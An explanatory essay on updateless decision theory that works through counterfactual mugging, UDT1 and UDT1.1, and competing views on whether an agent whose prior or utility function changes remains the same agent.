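# Whether an agent whose probabilities or utilities change is still the same agent in updateless decision theory

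## What updateless decision theory is and where change becomes a puzzle

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one answer. Wei Dai (2009) first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosted much of the later discussion. Yudkowsky (2016) names Vladimir Nesov as its co-inventor in *Updateless decision theories*.

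An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It judges policies using its prior, the probabilities it assigns before making those observations, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average, weighted by the prior, of the numbers that the agent's utility function gives to outcomes according to how much the agent values them. The agent then does what the policy prescribes, even if it has since learned something that makes another action look better.

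The theory takes the prior and the utility function as given. But people change their minds about what is worth wanting, and sometimes about how likely things were to begin with. If a UDT agent changes in either way, is it still the same agent, or has a different agent replaced it?

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. To rule out the usual ways around the problem, Nesov stipulates that you will never meet Omega again, that paying changes nothing else in the world, and that you hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't have bound yourself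 by a contract.

Only two policies matter, paying when asked and refusing when asked.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value by the prior | Expected value after conditioning on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prior gives each face of the coin a probability of one half, so paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. The last column comes from conditioning, which means replacing each possibility's prior probability with its probability given what the agent has observed. Given tails, tails has probability 1 and heads has probability 0, so the $10,000 no longer counts and paying is worth −$100. An agent that chooses by these later probabilities is called updateful, and it keeps its money. A UDT agent pays because it still chooses by the prior.

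Omega need not be infallible for this. If it predicts either policy correctly with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 under the prior and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), since Omega will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying is better when q exceeds 0.505.

According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that if you can commit beforehand to paying, you should, but they disagree about what to do if you never had that chance. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, you should do X when Y happens. Another replied that the coin has already landed, the game won't be repeated, and paying the $100 gains you nothing.

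Chris Leong and the forum user Cousin_it suggested a symmetric variant that is meant to break the tie. Whichever way the coin falls, Omega asks for $100, and it pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid on the other face. Someone who pays either way ends up with $9,900, and someone who refuses either way ends up with nothing. This is a good reason to care about what one would have done in the other branch, but it is a weaker reason to pay in the original problem, where someone who pays on tails gets nothing back in that branch.

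Yudkowsky points out that in normal problems, choosing a policy by the prior leads to the same behaviour as choosing an action after conditioning. If what the agent receives on tails depends only on what it does on tails, the best policy lists the best action for each observation. The two methods lead to different behaviour when a payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, and a predictor like Omega creates that dependence.

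Demski's *Coherent Care* argues against the view that UDT and its rivals can be reconciled because they address different questions, UDT the question of the best policy and the others the question of the best action. Even if the questions differ, the agent facing Omega must still either hand over the money or keep it.

### The recipe and what goes into it

Wei Dai wrote the theory as an algorithm, the first version of which is now called UDT1. The agent is a program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Its designer supplies a list of world programs, each a candidate for the universe the agent lives in, and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. The agent also has what Wei Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run if S returned a given output.

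McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule more formally. Let E be a complete set of execution histories, one for each world program. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that those histories would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X, and let U(E) be their utility. The algorithm computes

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for every possible output Y, summing over all E, and returns the output with the highest total.

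In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads in one world program and tails in the other. If the algorithm returns "pay" on the input "tails", M puts all its probability on the pair of histories in which the agent gains $10,000 in the heads program and loses $100 in the tails program. The utility function weights each program by one half, so the total is again 4,950. Wei Dai's worked version swaps the faces of the coin and starts the agent with $100. Paying then comes to 5,050 and refusing to 100, which is also a difference of 4,950.

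The heads program stays in this sum at its full weight even when the input is "tails", because Omega's payment in that program depends on what S returns for "tails". The algorithm may ignore a world program if nothing in it depends on the algorithm's present output, since such a program adds the same amount to every option. The informal explainer *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) likewise says that the decision affects both universes and that they carry equal weight whatever the agent has seen.

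UDT1 had a flaw, which Wei Dai corrected in February 2010. LessWrong's entry on UDT illustrates the flaw with another coin toss. An experimenter shows the agent how the coin landed and offers it $10 or $20. She also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and she pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent using UDT1 picks an output for the input it has received. If it expects that its counterpart, who sees the other side of the coin, would say "$10", it also says "$10", because answering "$20" would earn nothing. The counterpart can reason the same way, so both can end up choosing $10 instead of $20.

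The corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole input-output mapping at once. In McAllister's notation it computes, for every mapping f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

then picks the mapping f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X returns f*(X). In the $10-or-$20 game there are four mappings. "$20 on both faces" earns $20, "$10 on both faces" earns $10, and the two mixed ones earn nothing, so UDT1.1 always says "$20". A comment by Wei Dai under *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on making the theory computable, quotes his explanation of the slip: he had assumed that choosing each output well would add up to choosing the best overall strategy, and then he found an apparent counterexample.

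The mapping f* does not depend on any input, so the algorithm can compute it before the first observation arrives and then just look up the answer. M, U and the weights on the world programs are given at the start, and no step of either version changes them. (Wei Dai counts the weights as part of the agent's preferences, while LessWrong's entry describes them as prior beliefs, but in both descriptions they are set before the calculation begins.) *UDT1.01* objects to this because UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about its environment, and the problem description includes that information without explaining where it came from.

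### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. LessWrong's entry presents dynamic inconsistency as the problem UDT was meant to solve. For example, a person is dynamically inconsistent if they set an early alarm in the evening and switch it off in the morning because sleep has become relatively more appealing overnight.

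Counterfactual mugging produces a similar reversal without any change in the agent's tastes. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory rates it by the outcomes one should expect given that one takes it. An agent following either theory refuses to pay Omega once it knows that the coin fell tails. But the evidential agent would have committed to paying if asked at any time before it learned how the coin fell. The causal agent would have committed only if asked before Omega examined it to make the prediction, because a later commitment cannot influence what Omega finds.

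Philosophers do not all use the term "dynamic consistency" in the same way. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls an agent's choices dynamically consistent when a plan is "rationally choosable" if and only if it is "rationally implementable". Roughly, a plan is choosable if you could rationally settle on it while sure you would follow it, and implementable if you could rationally do what it prescribes at each step. An updateful agent fails this test with Omega because it could rationally settle in advance on paying if the coin lands tails, but could not rationally pay once it does.

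Sylvester Kollin raised a different usage of "dynamic consistency" in the comments on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts its own later choices and makes only plans that it will follow. It refuses to pay Omega, but it never abandons a plan, because it never planned to pay. Wei Dai replied that such an agent still seems to lack "self-endorsement", because before learning how the coin fell, it would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could. Schwarz's definition, the one that matters for UDT, already covers this failing because it assumes the agent would stick to the plan being tested.

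In that sense UDT1.1 is consistent almost by construction. EU(f) does not depend on the current input, so the mapping that was best before the toss is still best after it. But this holds only if M, U and the weights stay the same. If any of them changes, a different mapping may be best.

### Three kinds of change

Reading "updateless" as a ban on changing one's mind about anything conflates three things that can happen to an agent. One commenter under Nesov's post, for example, took the essence of UDT to be that you set your policy now and never update it.

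The agent can learn from evidence and act on it without changing its prior. When Omega announces "tails", the agent follows the "tails" entry of its mapping. Wei Dai's example of an urn with five red and five white balls shows that such an agent can make the same forecasts as one that conditions on every draw. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns more for more accurate forecasts. Its best policy is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is one half at first and four ninths after one red ball is drawn. In the comments on Soto's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described learning, from an updateless standpoint, as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would want.

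The agent can also change the prior itself. The comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* supply a case. Nomega is a second being, as honest and as good at prediction as Omega, and it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent has never thought of such a being. Its prior covers only Omega, and paying is worth $4,950. Then the idea of Nomega occurs to it, and it adopts a new prior on which it had a 40 per cent chance of meeting Nomega and a 60 per cent chance of meeting Omega. By the new prior a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.6 × 4,950 = $2,970, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × 10,000 = $4,000. The best policy has flipped. (It flips as soon as the chance of Nomega passes about 33 per cent.)

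Conditioning could not have produced this result, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the prior already covers, and the old prior did not include Nomega. Coming to consider such a new possibility is usually called awareness growth. An agent might also change its prior without thinking of anything new, for instance because it decides that it chose the old one on a bad principle.

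People confuse evidence with a change of prior partly because a single event can involve both. If a stranger tells the agent about Nomega, the stranger's words are evidence, but it is a separate question whether the agent should now judge all its policies from a different prior.

Finally, the agent can change its utility function. Suppose it used to care only about money, but now also thinks giving in to a demand like Omega's is wrong, and as bad as losing $20,000. Its probabilities haven't changed. Paying is now worth the equivalent of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 20,100 = −5,050 dollars, and refusing is still worth nothing.

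Receiving evidence raises no puzzle about identity in UDT, because the mapping f* has an entry for each input and the same prior and utility function are behind all of them. A change of prior or utility function does raise one. Suppose that on Monday an agent's best policy includes paying Omega. On Tuesday its prior or utility function changes in one of the ways just described. On Wednesday Omega asks for $100, and refusing is now best by the agent's current prior and utility function. Under UDT an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior, but on Wednesday it is unclear which prior that is. If this is still Monday's agent, refusing either breaks its own policy or corrects it. If it is a new agent, refusing doesn't break its policy, and Monday's policy may have no more authority over it than a stranger's would. UDT's formulas define the best policy for a given prior and utility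 function, but they contain no rule for when two such pairs belong to one agent.

There are four main answers.

- On the replacement view, which people have stated mostly in scattered forum comments, an agent's prior and utility function are fixed parts of what it is, so a change in either is best described as one agent giving way to another.
- *You're Not One "You"* draws the line much earlier and treats the person before the toss, the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails as distinct agents already, each of whom may care about different things.
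- Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, hold that one and the same agent can revise its prior when its awareness grows, and can go on being updateless by judging its policies from the revised prior.
- The last answer extends that openness to values, so that an agent may revise its utility function as well and still count as the agent that it was.

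## The view that beliefs and values are fixed, so any change makes a different agent

On the replacement view, the agent who planned on Monday to pay Omega and the agent who refuses on Wednesday are different agents. The view's plainest statement is a comment in an early LessWrong exchange about whether people could change what they should expect to happen to them by changing what they care about. One participant rejected the idea that an agent could control its future experiences by changing how much it cared about certain of its future selves. Someone replied: "You can't change your preference. The changed preference won't be yours." "Preference" here seems to include the prior as well as the utility function. The exchange gave a similar answer to whether a person could start caring about being rescued into a simulation, which was that whatever was cared about after the change would not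 be what the original person cares about.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind the view runs roughly as follows.

1. A prior and a utility function specify an updateless agent. Given both, the calculation settles which policy the agent follows.
2. Evidence enters only as an input to that policy.
3. So nothing the agent learns alters its prior or its utility function.
4. So a system that judges policies by a new prior or a new utility function is not the agent that the old ones specified.

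The first premise follows from the definition of UDT. Some writers call updatelessness "priorism", a name that *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* mentions. The premise about evidence comes from UDT1.1. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that stores the best mapping f* never has to calculate an expected utility again. The agent then has no further use for its prior, so evidence cannot change it later.

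The conclusion gets much of its appeal from what UDT is for. An updateful agent that has seen tails behaves just like an agent that never cared what happens on heads. One motive for UDT was to stop observations from wiping out part of what an agent cares about in this way. Now suppose an agent could replace its prior whenever it liked and still count as the same agent following UDT. After seeing tails, it could adopt a new prior that gives tails probability t. Paying Omega would then be worth

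10,000(1 − t) − 100t = 10,000 − 10,100t

which is negative once t exceeds about 0.99. An agent that raised t to 1 would refuse, exactly as an updateful agent does, and could still claim to have followed the policy that was best by its prior. UDT would rule out nothing. The replacement view blocks this manoeuvre: the agent with the new prior may be following UDT, but it is not the agent that faced the toss, and it has not kept that agent's policy.

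An agent also has a reason, by its own standards, to treat a change in its values as a loss. Suppose Monday's agent cares only about money but will turn into one that refuses to pay Omega on principle. If Omega can foresee this, the change costs Monday's agent $4,950 on average. To the agent on Monday, the change looks more like giving control to someone with different aims than like becoming wiser.

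### How an agent with a fixed prior learns

An agent whose prior never changes can still learn in Yudkowsky's sense, which is to react to information in the way its past self would want. In the same reply to Soto, he argued that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything unless someone is set on punishing it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on what it finds out, but pointed out that the prior determines in advance which information is worth depending on.

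The urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with its five red and five white balls, shows how a fixed policy can do the work of learning. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent gives all of them equal weight. If it forecasts a red ball with probability p, it scores log p when the ball is red and log(1 − p) when the ball is white, and it wants the highest average score. Consider the entry in its policy for the history "one red ball". Half of the orders, 1,814,400, begin with red. In 806,400 of those the second ball is also red, and in the other 1,008,000 it is white. Added up over all the orders, this entry contributes

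806,400 · log p + 1,008,000 · log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9.

The orders that begin with white keep their full weight in the prior. The agent never uses this entry in those orders, so they don't affect it, and as Wei Dai remarks, the agent doesn't need to set their probability to zero and rescale the rest. In his sample run the first five balls were red, red, white, white and red, and the forecasts were 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and 0.5. The agent's prior and utility function stayed the same throughout, although an onlooker would say that it was changing its mind after nearly every draw.

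An agent can learn in this way only what its prior allows for. Suppose the urn really holds ten red balls. After five reds, the agent forecasts that a sixth is impossible. When the sixth ball is red, the agent has a history that none of the 3,628,800 orders in its prior produces. Whatever it forecasts next adds nothing to its total, so it has no basis in its calculation for preferring one forecast to another. A person in that position would conclude that they had been wrong about the urn. On the replacement view, anyone who draws that conclusion and starts judging policies by it is a new agent with a better prior.

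### What the early writers assumed

A later LessWrong discussion of UDT2 gives some evidence that the people who developed UDT held this view. In UDT2, the agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, spends a short time looking for the best policy from there, and applies that policy to its present situation. The person who opened the discussion found it suspicious that the agent sets aside so much of what it knows but keeps its present utility function. One reply explained that people working on UDT2 assumed that an agent should keep an unchanging preference, separate from its knowledge. According to the reply, going back to the earlier state was a way of preserving the preference held there. If the agent's "current" utility function was different, that was a bug, and the function had no effect once the agent adopted UDT.

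A further reply called this a simplifying assumption, and said that early writers usually left out the case of an agent that doesn't know its own preference. This helps in interpreting the early texts, but assuming that preferences stay the same doesn't commit a writer to the claim that an agent with changed preferences would be a different agent.

Wei Dai's early posts don't make that stronger claim either. *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't discuss what would follow if the agent's world programs or utility function changed. In the comments, Dai considered a variant in which the agent does whatever its creator would have entered in a lookup table covering every possible input. The agent would be given the creator's prior, utility function and memory as they were at the time of coding, and would act on them from then on.

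Another commenter there had the intuition that if agent Q creates R and R creates S, perhaps S should decide by Q's beliefs, even where R's were different. The commenter added that an agent also creates its own later states, and that all these creations are parts of one computational process. On this suggestion, one can hold an agent to its original prior without accepting the replacement view's claim that a new prior would make a new agent.

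Wei Dai came closer to the subject in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which compares ways to design a selfish agent. One design has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, written in when the agent is created. Another has a utility function that changes, or "learns", as the agent makes observations. Wei Dai's example of the second design is a variant of UDT, which he describes as one agent whose utility function changes. A reader commented that "selfish" in the post seemed to mean something like "not updateless". The comment questions whether such an agent is updateless but doesn't address whether it remains the same agent from one observation to the next.

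The phrase "a different agent" does appear in another LessWrong exchange, where a self-described informed outsider had raised doubts about timeless and updateless theories. A participant explained that in ordinary Bayesian reasoning the agent updates its model of the world, while in UDT the model stays the same "but the selected agents change". (The participant later corrected "model" to a set of possible worlds.) The doubter paraphrased this as saying that the agent can tell its map from the territory, so it can change its map if it needs to and "become a different agent", but immediately wondered whether this was right. The paraphrase is weak evidence that anyone held the replacement view, because it was tentative and came from someone still working out what the theory says.

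### The prior as a measure of caring

It is fairly easy to believe that new values make a new agent. It is harder to believe this of a new prior, since correcting one's beliefs seems to be part of being a good agent. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) offers a way to remove the difference. The post considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is;
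- all of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in;
- worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is;
- all of them are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Wei Dai objected to all four accounts mainly because the weights look arbitrary. They are supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. Even a prior that treats the world as the output of a general-purpose computer fed random input depends on which computer one picks. He leaned towards the account based on caring because people are allowed to have arbitrary values and because it fits UDT well.

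A LessWrong post from 2010 describes what may be the usual picture of a UDT agent on this account. The agent cares about each possible world according to how probable that world seemed to its builders when they wrote its source code. It never comes to care more about the world that turns out to be actual. If the agent values what happens in each world independently of the others, its utility function has the form

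U(E₁, E₂, …) = Σ pr(Pᵢ) · uᵢ(Eᵢ)

where pr(Pᵢ) is the weight of world program Pᵢ and uᵢ(Eᵢ) is the value of that program's running in the way Eᵢ describes. The builders write U into the agent, and the weights go in with it. In counterfactual mugging the heads program has a weight of one half. To lower that weight to zero after seeing tails would be to stop caring about what happens on heads. So if the weights measure caring, a new prior is a new set of values, and anyone who thinks new values make a new agent should think the same of a new prior. (Whether a change of probability really comes to the same thing as a change of utility is a separate question.)

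In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a reader asked why people shouldn't adopt a more pleasant prior, on which everything works out as they wish. Wei Dai answered that this presumably isn't the reader's actual prior, because the reader also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to make them better. Dai added that people don't switch priors for the same reason they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. Dai thus treats priors and utility functions alike and gives a reason not to change them, but doesn't address whether an agent that did so would still be the same agent.

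In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai notes that UDT assumes agents have no indexical values, which are values that refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about what happens to me, here or now. The assumption comes from the utility function, which takes a complete set of histories as its input, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me".

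Suppose a machine is about to copy you into two rooms. The copy in room 1 will choose whether to keep $10 or give it up so that the copy in room 2 gets $15. Before the copying, you may well prefer the $15, since you have no reason to favour either copy. Afterwards, the copy in room 1 prefers to keep the $10 if it cares about itself. It would describe its values in the same words as before ("I want money for myself"), but it has reversed its ranking of the two histories. UDT cannot represent this reversal, because a function of whole histories can rank them in only one way.

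Wei Dai observes that humans seem to have indexical values, and he lists how to handle them as an unsolved problem. Such values are also a problem for the view that any change in values makes a different agent. Someone who cares most about the present week ranks possible histories differently each week. On this view, either UDT doesn't describe that person or the person becomes a new agent every week.

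### Whether the argument proves its conclusion

If UDT takes the prior and the utility function as given, and evidence enters only as an input, then no agent can arrive at a new prior just by applying UDT to its evidence. Something else must have produced the new prior, such as a programmer, an injury or a philosophical argument. To conclude that the old agent is gone, one must also assume that an agent stays the same agent only as long as its prior and utility function stay the same, and that assumption is the replacement view itself.

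The word "specify" makes it easy to miss the difference between what an agent does and which agent it is. A setting of 20 degrees specifies what a thermostat will do. If someone turns the dial to 22, the thermostat follows a different rule but is still the same thermostat.

A defender can reply that a UDT agent is unlike a thermostat because it is an algorithm, not the device that runs it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* does ask the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm, and an algorithm with different weights is a different algorithm, just as adding two is a different operation from adding one. This reply is correct, but it makes the conclusion true by the definition of "agent". The computer or person that ran the first algorithm on Monday still exists on Wednesday and is running the second, and one can still ask whether that computer or person has any reason to stick to Monday's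 policy.

The definition also covers more than its defenders are likely to want. UDT1.1 takes as given not only the prior and the utility function but also M, the subroutine that estimates how the world programs would run. The best policy depends on all three. If everything given at the start is part of the agent's identity, then an agent that got better at arithmetic would also become a different agent. A defender could answer that M is only a skill, while the prior and utility function express what the agent wants. That distinction is reasonable, and the caring account of the prior supports it, but it has to come from a view about what matters in an agent, because UDT's formulas treat all three the same way.

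The people who first discussed UDT didn't treat the definition as obvious. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, several of them considered an AI that starts with causal decision theory and rewrites itself to use a better one. One commenter thought the rewritten AI would have distorted preferences, and said that the line between an algorithm and its preferences is, strictly speaking, arbitrary. Even so, this commenter described the AI as rewriting itself.

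One participant in the exchange about rescue simulations objected more directly that if "me" covers even a fraction of a lifetime, and not just the present instant, then "my preference is actually pretty malleable while preserving the sense of identity". The participant imagined a superintelligence gradually altering someone's brain so that they gave far more weight to futures in which they win each day's lottery. The changes would not have to be more sudden than those the person had already lived through. The participant still thought the new preference would be bad for the person, who would be severely disappointed at every draw.

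The replacement view tends to conflate the claim that an alteration is bad for a person with the claim that it creates a new one, and that example separates the two. The alteration may well be bad for the person, and the earlier self would have good reason to resist it, but it is still the same person who is disappointed at each draw. A defender can insist that the disappointed person is someone new, but the disagreement would then be only about the use of the word "agent", not about the brain, the memories or the lottery.

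### Agents who do not know their own prior or values

The argument assumes an agent with a definite prior and utility function, but people don't have either in any form they could write down. In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and asked how he could find out except by listening to arguments. He thought it made little sense to fill in the vague parts at random so as to resemble a rational agent as directly as possible.

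Another commenter answered that an agent can have a completely specified, unchanging preference and still not know everything about it. A computer program's source code settles whether the program will ever halt, but you may run the program for as long as you like without finding out. A proof can tell you the answer without changing the program. In the same way, an argument might help people work out what their fixed preference implies. There is a similar move for priors. A comment in the rescue-simulation exchange suggested that the only thing observations teach is what one's prior already was. (When someone called the line of thought crazy, the reply was "Yes, quite absurd.")

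This lets the replacement view account for many apparent changes. The agent who came to think on Tuesday that giving in to Omega is wrong may always have cared about this and only then noticed. If so, its utility function never changed, and no new agent has appeared. Its plan on Monday to pay was a mistake about what its values required.

The view offers no test for telling such a discovery from a replacement. Suppose that a person would come to reject Omega's demand if they read one book first, and to accept it if they read another first. At most one of these outcomes can be what they valued all along, yet either would feel to them like a discovery. The commenter who defended fixed preferences recognized that if a person's final preference depends on which arguments they happen to hear, the arguments have altered it, which is bad by the standard of the original preference. But a person who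 refuses to listen never gets a clearer view of anything close to the original. The commenter concluded that there is a trade-off, and added that a fully rational agent with preferences as rich as a human being's may be impossible, although less rational agents aspire to be one.

If that is right, the replacement view can't settle the case it was meant to settle when the agent is a person. Deciding whether Wednesday's refuser is the same agent as Monday's planner requires knowing what the planner really valued, which even the planner didn't know.

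## The view that every change of information already makes a different agent

On the replacement view, an agent that sees a coin land tails is still the same agent, because evidence is only an input to its policy. By contrast, *You're Not One "You"*, an essay crossposted to LessWrong from the blog MidWittgenstein, counts the person before the toss and the person after it as separate agents. On this view, people call both of them "you" because they are so alike and usually cooperate so well, but they may judge a choice differently or even want different things.

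The blogger is mainly criticising supporters of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. FDT also recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, and its supporters think evidential and causal decision theory are wrong to recommend refusing. The blogger thinks these supporters have mistaken a conflict between several agents for one agent's error.

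### The coin toss with one person and with three

The essay uses a version of counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. Someone offers you a fair coin toss in which you win $2 on heads if and only if a nearly perfect predictor expects that you would pay $1 on tails. You accept, and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 and being someone who refuses was worth nothing, but now paying only costs you $1.

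The blogger then splits the player into three people. Alice receives the offer. Bob gets $2 on heads if and only if the predictor expects that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

| Clare's policy | Bob's gain on heads | Clare's gain on tails | Value to Alice before the toss | Value to Bob before the toss | Value to Clare after tails |
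|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 | $1 | −$1 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Alice and Bob want Clare to pay, but she would rather not. Calling her irrational would be odd, since she bears the whole cost of the deal and only Bob can gain from it.

According to the blogger, the one-person toss has the same structure, except that its Alice, Bob and Clare are much more similar and causally connected. Suppose each of them wants the best average result for the people she might yet become. Before the toss, those people include some who see heads and some who see tails. The person who sees tails can only become people who have seen tails, so the $2 no longer matters to her. When she refuses, neither she nor the person before the toss has reasoned badly, but their goals are imperfectly aligned.

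The blogger reaches the same verdict on Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver who is good at predicting people will rescue you from the desert only if he expects you to pay him in town. Once in town, you no longer need the driver, so while you are still in the desert you have good reason to make sure that the person in town will pay, either by making a binding commitment or by changing your own character. Some supporters of FDT regard such measures as needless steps that only a bad theory requires. The blogger considers them a normal way for agents with different aims to coordinate.

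The comparison with Clare depends on more than her being a different person from Bob. The blogger grants that she would pay if she had Alice's preferences, and she would still be Clare. But making her kinder wouldn't be enough. Suppose she values Bob's money as highly as her own and then learns that the coin fell tails. Bob gets nothing whatever she does, so paying costs a dollar and helps nobody. She will pay only if she still gives heads a weight of one half after learning that it didn't happen.

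So in the one-person toss, the difference in aims that the blogger describes is the effect of conditioning. Calling it a difference in aims is reasonable if the weights on possible worlds measure how much an agent cares about them, as Wei Dai was inclined to think. But a supporter of UDT can then reply that a person who sees tails may keep Alice's aims, and that under UDT she should. The three-person story can't settle this, because Clare is selfish by stipulation. The blogger claims only that the agents in the one-person case "plausibly" care about different things.

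If the essay is right, changing an agent's prior or utility function has no special effect on its identity. The planner on Monday and the refuser on Wednesday would be different agents, but so would the planner and someone who has only heard how a coin landed. In practice, the importance of a change would depend on how much the agents' aims differ.

### The charge of circularity

Supporters of FDT often argue from results. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. One of their cases is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box contains $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it expected you to take that box alone. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz accepts these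 results but still thinks taking both is rational, because it guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one.

The essay helps explain why the two sides can agree on the results and still disagree about what is rational. In the $2 toss, people who pay do better on average, but that average covers both faces of the coin, which is the agent's standard before the toss. The two sides disagree about whether an agent who has seen tails should still use that standard, so using it to show that paying is better assumes the answer.

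The blogger admits that the same argument from an evidential decision theorist would also be circular. She could say that her theory always gives the highest expected value given the agent's evidence, but that is her own standard. The blogger calls the choice of whose expected value to maximise a "free parameter" and doubts that there is an objective way to set it. Intuition probably favours keeping the dollar, though people can reason themselves into either intuition. Decision theory is about what an agent should do given its goals, and the blogger doesn't see how it could establish what several agents should all care about.

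The charge is sound as far as the $2 toss goes, but it doesn't depend on there being several agents. A commenter observed that the blogger had independently discovered that decision theories lack a performance metric, and the blogger agreed that this could be separated from the multi-agent point. Someone who considers herself one person throughout can still score the game either by its average before the toss or by what she stands to gain now.

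### One decision or a shared identity

Another commenter on the essay sees the main conflict as one between updatelessness and expected utility. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy. For someone who wants money, handing over a dollar on tails makes no sense as a separate act and is correct only as part of the policy. But the commenter argues that the usual reason for maximising expected utility is that an agent's many decisions ought to cohere with one another. An agent that makes only one decision has no others for it to cohere with, so it has no reason to rank policies by expected utility.

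For example, an agent in the $2 toss could rank policies by their worst outcome. It would refuse, because the worst result of refusing is $0 and the worst result of paying is −$1. It makes no later decisions, so it could never contradict this one.

This is a problem for UDT, which uses expected utility to choose policies. Leong quotes a similar view from the researcher Scott Garrabrant in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Garrabrant thinks expected utility maximisation is a mistake because, as far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that agents stop caring about worlds where they observed something different.

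To the commenter, some consistency between actions still seems valuable in its own right, which counts against pure updatelessness. An updateless agent's actions belong together because a single decision directs them all, but an updateful agent's actions have no such common source, so "some different kind of shared identity" must connect them. Even if one treats the actions before the toss, on heads and on tails as those of different agents, there is reason to recognise a larger entity that includes those agents and has consistent preferences.

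The comment doesn't explain what this shared identity consists of. Demski has argued that an agent's decisions share a purpose, which is one candidate. The blogger could also answer that a person who sees tails continues the projects of the person before the toss because the two are well aligned in nearly everything, and that no larger entity is needed to explain this. Still, the reply shows that anyone who splits a person into separate agents at every observation has to explain why those agents' actions fit together so well outside problems with predictors.

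### Following a less informed agent

According to the essay, learning something produces a different agent. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Decisions ontologically shifting to determinism*, said instead that forgetting something produces a different agent.

The post asks how to compare options if a person's brain state allows only one choice. It proposes imagining a complete and consistent universe for each option, including whatever past that option requires, and choosing between these universes as if from outside. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where you can't see whether the $1 million is there, one universe contains an agent who takes one box and gets $1 million, and another contains an agent who takes both and gets $1,000. The imagined chooser prefers the first universe and is separate from both agents.

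The commenter suggested that updateless decisions likewise belong to a different agent, one that knows less. On this view, if you set aside your knowledge that the coin fell tails, you become that agent. More generally, you can remain yourself and interact with it. The other agent makes the decision, and, in the commenter's words, "You choose whose decision to follow". The commenter compared this to acausal trade, in which parties with no causal contact cooperate by reasoning about one another.

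In the $2 toss, a person who sees tails might follow an adviser who knows the rules but not how the coin fell. The adviser calculates that paying is worth $0.50 on average and recommends it, so she pays. She has to base her decision to follow the adviser on what kind of agent it is, before looking at its policy. If she read the policy first and kept only the parts she liked, she would reject the instruction to pay and so act updatefully.

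In what the commenter calls "UDT proper", the adviser is as ignorant as possible. Such an adviser may know too little to compute a policy or even write one down, and it may not have a clear idea of what the person values. In practice, then, someone has to decide how much the adviser should know, and this can determine the answer. If the adviser gives tails probability t, paying is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

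so it recommends paying only when t is below two thirds. An adviser who thinks the coin is fair recommends paying, while one who has seen tails recommends keeping the dollar. Choosing an adviser therefore sets the essay's free parameter. When someone in the thread asked how much one should forget, nobody answered.

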